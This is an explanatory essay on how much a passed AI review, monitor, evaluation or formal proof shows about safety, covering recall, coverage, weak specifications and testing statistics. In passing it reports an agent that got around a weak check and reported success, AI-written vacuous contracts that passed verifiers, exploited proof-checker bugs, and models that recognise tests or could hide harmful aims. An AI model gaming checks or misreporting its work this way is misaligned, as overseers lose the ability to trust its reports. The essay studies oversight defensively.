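# What a passed review shows about the safety of an AI system

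## What an oversight check is and what its pass claims

An oversight check is an examination of an AI system or its output that ends in a verdict on whether it is acceptable. Developers run these checks on their models before release and during use. Software teams run them on AI-written code, and outside organisations run them on the developers. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government research body), defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties. A check with little of this ability still produces verdicts, most of which will be passes.

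Suppose a software team uses an AI reviewer. The reviewer has approved 1,000 proposed code changes, and the team has merged them all. Nobody knows how many bad changes it would have stopped, because nobody has tested it on changes they already knew to be bad. The record could have come from a careful reviewer working on good code or from a reviewer that approves nearly everything.

The example is close to current practice. GitHub, which hosts code for software projects, sells an AI reviewer called Copilot code review. It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for inspection before they join the main code. Many projects require a set number of approvals before merging a change. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) reports that, since September 2026, an approval from Copilot can count toward that number. The feature is off by default, and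 administrators can restrict it to chosen parts of the code.

### The parts of a check

Every check examines a system, which in the example is the proposed change together with the code it will join. The check also has a property, which is the statement about the system that one wants to be true, such as "This change lets no outsider read customer records." "This change is fine" hardly counts as a property, because two engineers could agree on every fact about the code and still disagree about whether the change is fine. A defect is any way the system fails to have the property, so a team can't settle what counts as a defect until it has settled the property.

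The checker is the person, tool or organisation that examines the system and returns a verdict. It can base that verdict only on what it sees. Many early AI reviewers saw just the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI gave its reviewer the whole repository and the ability to run code. The reviewer then caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, since a change can look correct line by line and still break other code that depends on it.

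The information available to a checker can also vary from one review to the next. Copilot normally gathers context from the entire project, but according to GitHub's documentation, if the service behind this feature fails, Copilot still produces a review without that context. Copilot also reads its custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. This makes it easy to test new instructions, but it also means the author of a change can alter the instructions Copilot uses to review it.

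A check ends with a verdict, and a pass is a verdict in which the checker raises no objection. A pass can take several forms. By default, Copilot only comments on a change, without approving it or requesting revisions. In one programming environment that GitHub supports, a review with no findings ends with the message "Copilot did not comment on any files". Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight, which detects failures or deals with them afterwards, from control, which acts before or during operation to prevent them. A reviewer whose missing approval blocks a merge is part of a control, while one that only comments leaves the decision to whoever reads the comments.

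### The main kinds of oversight tool

Human review is the oldest kind of oversight check. A person who knows the system reads the change, the transcript or the test report, and signs off or objects. *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* (The Decoder, citing the Financial Times) reports that in March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon began to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon told IT Brew that only one of the outages was related to AI and that none involved AI-generated code (*What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, 2026). A reviewer may sign off without much scrutiny. Manheim and Homewood point to systems that include a person as a formality, with no real room for that person's judgment.

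AI code review has grown because there is now more code than people can read closely. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the AI developer rose 200% in a year, and that many changes were skimmed instead of read closely. In the company's tool, several AI agents look for bugs in parallel and check their findings to filter out false ones, and the tool posts the rest. The share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The tool comments on changes, but a person decides whether to approve them.

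Other tools examine the AI model itself. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes four surfaces they can examine: the model's internal activations, the reasoning text it writes while working (its chain of thought), its actions in the world, and the messages AI systems send each other.

A behavioural evaluation puts a model into situations the testers constructed and records what it does. Some of these situations are honeypots, which give the model an opportunity to misbehave. The evidence covers the situations the testers thought of. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagree about how much honeypot results mean, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

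Monitoring in use checks what a system does while it is working, often using a second AI model as the monitor. Taylor considers the chain of thought the most informative signal currently available for this. Watching actions alone works as a minimum for tasks in which a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Monitors can also miss things. UK AISI built one to catch models cheating on its capability tests. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, the institute tried it on cheating that staff had identified by hand. It therefore treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

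An auditing agent is an AI system that investigates another model for unwanted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built one that can chat with the target model, set its instructions, and use extra tools, such as one that forces the target to begin its answer with chosen words. When the agent's budget runs out, it submits ten guesses about what the target is hiding, and the run counts as a success if any guess is right. This standard is generous, because a developer deciding whether to release a model would still have to work out which of the ten guesses to believe.

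Inspection of internals, or white-box analysis, means examining the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The simplest version is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. Developers have begun to use probes in some products, but Taylor judges the more advanced techniques too immature for broad safety-critical use.

In a third-party audit, people outside the team that builds and runs a system examine it. The main reason to use outsiders is to avoid conflicts of interest. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) observes that they may lack access to critical data. An outside auditor may use any of the other tools, and may also interview staff and examine how the organisation works. Kim and colleagues use "audit" only for an examination of a system's outcomes and "assurance" for one that also covers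 the process behind them, though other writers use "audit" for both.

### Recall, false-alarm rate, precision and coverage

Suppose that the AI reviewer in the example examined 1,040 changes in all, objecting to 40 and approving 1,000. Suppose also that someone later learned the truth about every one of them, and that each bad change contained exactly one defect. The counts, which are invented, might be these:

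| | Bad changes | Sound changes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer objected | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Reviewer approved | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |
| Total examined | 100 | 940 | 1,040 |

Recall is the share of the defects shown to a checker that it finds, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. Some authors call it the detection rate, and others report its complement, the false-negative rate, which here is 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items the checker objects to, here 10 out of 940, or about 1.1%. Precision is the share of the checker's objections that are correct, here 30 out of 40, or 75%.

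The team can calculate precision from its ordinary records. An engineer can look into each of the 40 objections, and 30 turn out to be right, so precision is 75%. Recall also depends on how many of the 1,000 approved changes were bad, which nobody has checked. If none were bad, the reviewer found all 30 defects, a recall of 100%. If 270 were bad, it found 30 out of 300, a recall of 10%. Precision and the team's records on the day of the merge would be the same in both cases.

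In a real tool, the two numbers can be far apart. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 past code changes, each of which had introduced a bug that was later found and fixed. Of the comments made by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, 78.0% were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Even the best systems in the test found only about a third. Usefulness is a looser standard than precision, since a sensible suggestion about something other than the known bug also counts. But it is close to what a developer experiences when reading the comments, and a developer who finds most of them useful could easily conclude that the tool catches most bugs.

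There is a commercial reason to expect this pattern. People stop using a reviewer that keeps bothering them with false alarms, and Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI knowingly gave up some recall to avoid this. They want the reviewer to report the findings that maximise

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where P is a probability and C a cost. The first term is the expected saving if the finding is right. The other two are the cost of having a person check it and the expected damage if it is wrong. The expression scores findings, so a bug that the reviewer never suspected does not enter it at all. For a tool whose job is to help a busy engineer this seems a reasonable thing to maximise. It is a poor guide to how much an approval is worth. OpenAI itself sets the balance the other way for the automated checks it uses when training models to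 write code, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters more than avoiding false alarms.

Published figures tend to measure precision. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its tool's findings as incorrect, but its announcement doesn't include a figure for recall. The low rate suggests that few of the findings are wrong, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the tool missed.

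A checker's recall also varies with the kind of problem it is looking for. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with static analysis tools, programs that search code for bugs without running it. The tools found simple bugs more readily than complex ones. Their recall was higher for initialization errors, where a program uses a value that it never set, than for the more intricate buffer errors, where a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. The report recommends testing a tool on one's own code before relying on it.

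All of this concerns items that the checker examined. Coverage is the share of relevant items or behaviour that it examines. If the team in the example merged another 260 changes without review, the reviewer examined 1,040 of 1,300 relevant changes, a coverage of 80%. Even if the reviewer had perfect recall and caught every defect in the changes it examined, the 260 unreviewed changes could still contain any number of defects.

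The missing items are also unlikely to be a random sample. Copilot skips some file types, including the files that list the outside software a program depends on, where a change can bring in a great deal of new code. GitHub (2026) reports that, until late August 2026, Copilot also did not cover very large pull requests, or those written by bots when the review was requested automatically. One would expect more trouble in large changes, and Anthropic's tool, running on Anthropic's own code, has findings on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and on 31% of those under 50 lines.

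Review coverage of AI-written code in public projects looks low. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular repositories, found no recorded review for 61.38% of them. Of those with a review, 58.77% had reviews from AI agents only and 10.14% from humans only. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so true coverage is probably higher, though the records don't show by how much.

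### Three claims that a pass can stand for

When someone on the team says that a change "passed review", they may mean any of the following:

1. The steps were followed.
2. No defect was found.
3. No defect exists.

A log can support the claim that the steps were followed if it records the right things. By default, Copilot reviews a pull request once and does not review it again when the author adds to it, so a record of a review may refer to an earlier version of the code. GitHub avoids this problem for formal approvals by cancelling them when new code arrives. Even a perfect log shows only that the reviewer ran. This is assurance about procedure, as distinct from assurance about substance, which depends on whether the reviewer could have recognised a bad change.

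The statement "no defect was found" is true of all 1,000 approved changes in the table, including the 70 bad ones. It may also mean only that the reviewer reported no defect. OpenAI's reviewer can be told to report only the most critical and certain problems, to share as many findings as possible, or something in between. Under the first instruction, it may notice a possible problem and not report it.

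People care most about the claim that no defect exists, and it is false for those 70 changes. A formal proof can establish it for some narrow, exactly stated properties. Otherwise, one has to infer it from the fact that the review found nothing, and the strength of that inference depends on recall and coverage, neither of which appears in the approval. Makers of these tools warn their users about this. GitHub's documentation states that Copilot is "not guaranteed to spot all problems" and recommends a human review as well. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Yet once an administrator turns on Copilot's approvals, each one satisfies the merge rule just as a colleague's would. A team that has never tested its engineers on known bad changes does not know their recall either.

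## What it takes to verify a property

A proof can show that no defect exists, but only if someone has written the property down exactly. In the strict sense, verifying a system means proving that every behaviour it can have, within stated assumptions, satisfies a specification. As Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction*, such a proof covers even the strange cases nobody thought to test.

Testing checks only a sample of a system's behaviours. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all, so a tester tries a few and uses statistics to infer how the function behaves on the rest. A proof shows that a property holds for an arbitrary input, and therefore for every input, much as a proof in geometry covers every triangle.

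For a program that takes an input and returns an output, the usual claim has this form:

{P} C {Q}

Here C is the program, P is a condition on the input (the precondition) and Q is a condition on the output (the postcondition). The claim holds if, for every input that satisfies P and on which C finishes, the output satisfies Q. Together, P and Q form a contract. A verifier takes a program and its contract, works out which logical statements would have to be true for the claim to hold, and tries to prove each one. It passes the program only if it proves them all.

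### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a team wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. An engineer writes this postcondition, where b is the output list:

b[i] ≤ b[i+1] for every pair of neighbouring positions

An AI model writes a program and a proof, and the verifier passes them. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The proof is valid because the postcondition requires only that no neighbouring pair in the output be out of order, and an empty list has no pairs. A program that always returned [0, 0, 0] would also pass.

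The engineer forgot to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input list, a:

count(v, b) = count(v, a) for every value v

With this clause in the contract, the empty list fails. If the input is [3, 1, 3], the value 3 occurs twice in a and never in b, so the verifier can no longer prove the claim, and the team learns about the defect before anyone runs the program. Requiring only that the two lists have the same length would still allow [0, 0, 0], and requiring only that they contain the same set of values would allow [1, 3], which is missing a 3. Together, the ordering and counting clauses allow only [1, 3, 3].

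The proof must also establish more now. For a program that inserts the numbers one at a time into an ordered list, the proof must show that each insertion keeps the list in order and adds exactly one copy of the new number. The result for lists of any length follows by induction.

Even this contract doesn't cover speed or memory use, and a program that never finishes would satisfy it unless the team also required a proof that the program finishes.

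AI models write contracts with similar gaps. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that should swap the case of a letter. The AI-written contract covered only lowercase input and required only that the result be some capital letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into "A" would satisfy it. The verifier accepted this contract and another whose entire postcondition was "true".

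### From the wish to the world

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) described four levels with a gap between each and the next: the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. It helps to add a model of the system between the specification and the implementation, because a proof is about a mathematical description of the program, not the machine that runs it.

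A specification can look complete and still not match what the team wants. For example, a team may want customers' names in alphabetical order but write a specification that compares letters by their code numbers. Capital letters have lower code numbers than lowercase ones, so the specification puts "Zoe" before "adam".

The model may leave out a detail of the machine that runs the program. Many sorting programs find the middle of a list by computing (low + high) / 2. This is always correct if whole numbers in the model have no upper limit. On a machine with 32-bit numbers, the sum for a very long list can exceed the largest number available and come out negative, which makes the program fail.

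A compiler and a runtime library sit between the model and the running code. The compiler translates the program into machine instructions, and the library handles things like memory and files. An error in either can break a program whose proof is valid. The verifier is also a program, and a bug in it could make it accept an invalid proof.

Finally, even if the code runs exactly as intended, something outside it may go wrong. A memory chip may fail, or the list of customers may be missing someone. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a critic, Andrew Dickson, who makes this point about the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing.

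Engineers call everything that a proof relies on without establishing it the trusted computing base. It includes the specification.

### Bugs in verified software

Researchers have looked for bugs in software that came with proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams.

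The developers of one of the compilers, CompCert, had proved much of it correct. In its front end, which was unverified at the time, the researchers found six bugs that silently produced wrong code. Two more bugs came from its model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The next tool in line rejected the faulty instruction. The researchers used about six CPU-years trying to break CompCert, but found no wrong-code bugs in its middle end, where a compiler rearranges code to make it faster.

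That last result is also only a passed test, but the test could detect middle-end bugs. It had found them in every other compiler tested, including GCC, one of the most widely used, where they made up 49 of the 79 reported bugs.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied three systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They report in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that more than eight months of work turned up 16 bugs:

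| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, a build tool reported that the software had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A contract omitted the guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once |
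| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The proof of IronFleet, a serious system, contains the same kind of mistake as the sorting example. IronFleet's code made sure that a repeated request took effect only once, but the proved property didn't include this guarantee. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the guarantee part of the property they had set out to prove. A proof can't settle that kind of disagreement, because the two sides differ over what the property should include.

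Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that disables pieces of a program at random and looks for altered versions that still pass verification. Each one suggests that the specification may lack a clause. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts in one function and 8,015 in another to rediscover the IronFleet gap, so the method can be slow when nobody knows where to look.

These were research prototypes, and three systems are not many. But the pattern recurs in newer, AI-written software. In 2026, ten AI agents built and proved a version of zlib, a standard compression library, in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. One of the main theorems is that, for any data under a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. (Taken alone, this would also hold for two functions that did nothing at all, though the project has other proofs about the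 compression format.)

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent ran the program on nearly 106 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime library, which every Lean program relies on. It also found a crash in the program's archive reader, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes triggered the crash.

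### Specifications and proofs that AI models write

Proofs used to take too much work for most projects. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI is removing this obstacle. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) provides good evidence for that. It describes a project in which many Claude Code agents, working in parallel, verified the kernel of xv6, a small operating system. The project contains 1.6 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, and nobody has to read most of them, because Rocq checks the proofs.

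People don't have to trust most of the intermediate specifications either. If an agent's wrong description of one function conflicts with another part of the kernel, the proof of the final theorem fails. People do need to read the final theorem, the definitions it uses and the axioms it assumes. This is far less text, but a missing clause there would do the most damage.

AI models are not yet reliable at writing specifications, and several studies from 2026 show how misleading the word "verified" can be. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition at all, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separately written specification. The high acceptance rate is therefore weak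 evidence that the code met the specification. It is also little evidence of what the model could have done if asked for postconditions, because the system's example prompt contained none.

The same researchers' system rejects any component without a link to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. A link to a specification doesn't help much if the specification is weak. Their example is a contract for finding the largest number in a list that accepts any non-negative answer, including 0 for [5, 3, 7].

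*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 AI-written files, each with a program, a contract and a proof. It also checked whether each contract was trivial, whether it gave the right verdict on known inputs and outputs, and whether it was provably equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the files that the verifier had accepted passed all three checks without a flag. Some flags are probably false alarms, because failing to prove that two contracts are equivalent does not show that they differ. The researchers also picked out 61 of the 762 reference contracts for closer review and found likely defects in 36.

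A contract can also copy the program's mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), used 903 faulty programs that people submitted to programming contests. The researchers gave AI models each faulty program and its task description, without mentioning the fault, and asked for a specification. A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification. GPT-5.5 produced 727 specifications that were at least syntactically valid, and the faulty program passed 33 of them. Of those 33, 27 followed the program's error instead of the task description.

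With the same setup, 126 of 500 correct programs passed (25.2%), about seven times the rate for faulty programs (3.7%). A pass is therefore useful evidence that a program is correct, but it provides much less certainty than people associate with a proof.

Software can pass formal verification even when its specification contains an error. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software and proved it correct against its specifications. One cryptographic function for deriving keys had its parts in the wrong order and still met every proof obligation. Catching such errors requires a different kind of check, like comparing outputs with published test values, trying a connection with other software, or having a person read the specification.

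The same work describes an agent that got around a weak check and reported success. Bugs in the verifier matter more when an agent behaves this way. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers. Lean had accepted the disproof, but according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks every proof. The Lean (2026) release notes state that a malicious program could use this bug to get any theorem accepted, including false ones.

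The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. Running a second, independent checker helps, since two programs are less likely to share a bug, but errors can still get through. Lean's developers report in the notes on another kernel bug that a bogus proof got past both the kernel and an independent checker.

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a false proof that relied not on a kernel bug but on an option that lets Lean trust the result of running compiled code. For one operation on text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string where the compiled code gave the whole text. These results contradict each other, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything. A careful reader could still have caught the problem, because Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, and this list included the reliance on compiled code. Someone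 had to construct each of these bogus proofs on purpose, so they give little reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs, but they are a reason to be more careful with proofs from an AI system that is rewarded for passing.

### What people can prove about a neural network

All of this concerns programs that AI models write. Proving something about a model itself requires a property that can be stated exactly. Some of these properties are uninteresting, such as Hatfield-Dodds's example that the probabilities a language model assigns to pieces of text lie between 0 and 1.

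Some properties can be stated exactly only if a team gives up part of their meaning. "The agent never deletes files without permission" is a workable specification if "permission" means an entry in a log that the file system checks before each deletion. Engineers could prove this about the file system without analysing the model. But if a user asks an agent to "clean up this folder", people may disagree about what the user permitted, and the log can't resolve that.

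The standard example of a property that researchers can prove about a network itself is local robustness: small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. Take a network that sorts images into classes, where f_j(x) is its score for class j on image x. It is locally robust around an image x0 of class c, within a distance ε, if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j and every x with |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε for all i

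where x_i is the brightness of pixel i.

One way to prove this is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Consider an invented network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

s = h1 − h2

Suppose the network outputs "cat" when s is positive. When both inputs are 1, s is 2. If each input can vary by up to 0.25, both lie between 0.75 and 1.25. Then h1 lies between 1.5 and 2.5, h2 lies between 0 and 0.5, and s is at least 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The network therefore outputs "cat" for all of the infinitely many input pairs in that range.

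If each input can vary by 0.6, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the proof fails. The network is still robust, because s never falls below 0.8. The calculation combined the smallest h1 with the largest h2, and no single input produces both. An exact method avoids this by treating each hidden unit's "zero" and "above zero" cases separately, but with n hidden units there are up to 2^n combinations.

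Researchers have proved properties of this kind for small image classifiers and small control networks, but Hatfield-Dodds argued in a 2024 talk that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds also warned against treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, as the example above does, because the conclusions may then not apply to the network that actually runs.

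Local robustness is also a limited property, because a network can be robust and still mistake a dog for a cat. A small change is hard to define in text, where adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

"Has no harmful aims" is much further from a specification. It would need an exact definition of harm and a definition of what it means for a network to have an aim, stated in terms of the network's numbers or outputs. There is no agreed definition of either. Testing instead for "no output ever causes harm" would fail a well-meaning model that made a mistake and pass a malicious model that never had an opportunity to cause harm. Any definition of aims based on behaviour has the problem that a model might hide them. A definition based on internal activity requires knowing which patterns of numbers amount to an aim, and nobody knows that yet.

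### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

One response is to seek proofs about what an AI system can do to the world rather than about its aims. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends an earlier position paper on this approach, known as "guaranteed safe AI". In this design, a world model describes what each of the AI's outputs would cause, a safety specification describes which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks each output against both before it takes effect.

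In an electrical grid, for example, the AI might propose a plan for switching power lines, and the verifier would have to prove that the plan overloads none of them. The guarantee can be a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a component overheats. Hatfield-Dodds's point about billions of parameters is a weak objection to this design, because the verifier can check the plan without examining the network that produced it.

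Hatfield-Dodds also makes an objection that is harder to avoid, which is that the design moves the problem without solving it, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson similarly argues that any guarantee will apply only to a simplified picture of reality.

The defenders reply that a world model can be vague as long as it is right. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact figure. If the model allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps more, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in the world. They would add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup system when the two don't match.

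This answers the complaint about precision, but not the worry about omissions. If the world model leaves out a way the grid can fail, the proof would still succeed without covering that failure. The monitor might detect the failure in time if it is slow enough for the backup to take over. The defenders also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down for others to inspect. That seems to me a real advantage because it makes errors easier to find, though it doesn't make them less common.

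The choice of specification affects both how hard a proof is and what it establishes, as a dispute about DNA shows. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders of the proposal suggest proving the narrower property that a virus cannot infect a person because none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. They concede that even this is too hard at present. It is also a different property from safety, since a DNA sequence could presumably do harm in other ways.

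Critics also worry that a very capable AI could hide something harmful inside a plan that passes. The defenders propose requiring a proof that the plan is the only acceptable one, as [1, 3, 3] was in the sorting example. The AI could then only supply that plan or decline, which leaves it almost no room to hide anything. Few practical problems have exactly one acceptable solution, so the defenders would also accept a limit on how much choice the AI has.

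The two sides agree on more than the title of Hatfield-Dodds's talk suggests. Hatfield-Dodds wants safety research to include formal verification and objects mainly to overclaiming. The defenders accept that their approach isn't meant to shape a model's goals, and that it doesn't suit chatbots because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. The two sides still disagree about how many important uses of AI will have a world model good enough to support a proof.

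Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call guaranteed safe AI "speculative" but recommend a fairly similar approach. They consider it infeasible to understand an AI component well enough to assure it directly, so they would surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards that watch what it does and step in when necessary. But a guard also needs information about its surroundings. In a self-driving car, it has to know where the other vehicles are, which usually requires another AI model. Even if engineers proved that the guard always brakes when its sensors report a vehicle ahead, the car could still crash because the perception model failed to recognise a lorry.

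## How strongly a pass supports safety

Without a proof, a team that sees a pass still has to work out how likely the system is to have a defect. That likelihood depends on the checker's recall and false-alarm rate, and on how common defects were before the check.

Suppose 20% of the changes sent to an AI reviewer are bad, each with one defect, and the reviewer has a recall of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 changes, 200 are bad and 800 are sound. The reviewer approves 134 of the bad changes and 720 of the sound ones, so 134 of the 854 approved changes are bad. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a change has a defect only from 20% to 15.7%.

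For a general rule, let p be the chance of a defect before the check (the prior), r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. A bad change passes with probability 1 − r and a sound one with probability 1 − f. The share of all changes that are bad and pass is therefore p(1 − r), and the share that are sound and pass is (1 − p)(1 − f). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of a defect after a pass:

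odds after a pass = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

The odds before the check are p / (1 − p), and a pass multiplies them by (1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate). In the example, the odds start at 0.25 and the multiplier is 0.67 / 0.9 = 0.744. The new odds are 0.186, which is again a chance of 15.7%. An objection multiplies the odds by recall / false-alarm rate.

With a prior of 20%, the rule gives these results:

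| Recall | False-alarm rate | Chance of a defect after a pass | Chance of a defect after an objection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | (never objects) |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 33% | 10% | 15.7% | 45% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 95% | 10% | 1.4% | 70% |

The checker in the first row approves everything, so its passes leave the prior unchanged. Passes from the checker in the second row also leave it unchanged, because they are no more informative than if the checker objected to one in ten changes at random.

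Reducing false alarms does little to strengthen a pass. At a recall of 95%, removing every false alarm would lower the chance of a defect after a pass only from 1.4% to 1.2%. Losing recall weakens a pass much more. Suppose a vendor tunes a reviewer so that its false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1% and its recall falls from 60% to 33%. The chance of a defect after an objection rises from 60% to 89%, so users will probably like the new version. But the chance of a defect after a pass also rises, from 10% to 14.5%.

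The chance that a passed change is defective also depends on how common defects were before review. If a reviewer catches 95% of defective changes and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, a passed change has a 0.1% chance of being defective when 2% of submitted changes are defective, and a 7.7% chance when 60% are. A team that moves from careful human authors to an error-prone coding agent should therefore trust each approval less, even if the reviewer still catches the same share of defects.

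An overall recall figure can also hide differences between kinds of defect. Suppose that the reviewer with 33% recall finds 60% of simple bugs but only 6% of subtle ones, and that the 200 bad changes are split evenly between the two. It approves 40 changes with simple bugs and 94 with subtle ones, so subtle bugs make up 70% of the bad changes it approves, up from half of those submitted. If only the subtle bugs are dangerous, the recall relevant to safety is 6%.

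### Clean test records

Testers often run a system many times and report that it never failed. If the system fails a fraction q of the time, the chance of n clean tests in a row is

(1 − q)^n

A system that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 independent tests without a failure. A system that fails more often has a smaller chance. Statisticians therefore call 1% the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. After n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3 / n.

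The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the tests don't show that it is. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks would pass all 300 tests 74% of the time. If people gave it 100,000 tasks a day, it would fail about 100 of them.

The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, an upper bound of 1% on the rate of noticed failures becomes a bound of about 2% on the rate of actual failures. In general, dividing the bound by the fraction of failures noticed corrects for missed failures.

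The tests must also be independent and representative of real use. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is demanding even for ordinary software, because testers have to know what inputs the system will receive in operation and how often, draw their tests at random from that mix, and reproduce the real environment. Three hundred rewordings of one request to a chatbot are much closer to one test than to 300. The tests also stop being representative if the model recognises them and behaves differently as a result.

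### Very rare failures

The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of tests. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, testers need about three million tests without a failure.

In some fields the targets are far stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that only just met this target would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years to see a failure.

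Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after a clean record. If the observer knew nothing about the failure rate beforehand, and the system has run for t0 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t0 / (t0 + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it runs another 100 hours without failure is 91%. The chance falls to 50% for another 1,000 hours and 10% for another 9,000. Likewise, an observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before the chance of another billion reached 50%.

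Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing and repairing a program brings slower progress over time because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and repairing them brings smaller improvements. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A product on a million machines accumulates that much running time in less than two days, so faults this rare can still matter. After every repair, a cautious team also has to restart its record of failure-free operation, because the repair might have introduced a new fault.

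Engineers have long known about this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such tests can rarely demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Starting from partial knowledge

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, for example from analysing the design or proving parts of it correct. In principle, they could express this knowledge as a prior and update it with the test results, but few people could give a believable probability for every possible failure rate.

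With conservative Bayesian inference, engineers need only state how confident they are that the system has no faults. The method then assigns the remaining probability to whichever failure rate gives the worst prediction. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers start with 95% confidence, n hours of testing without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely.

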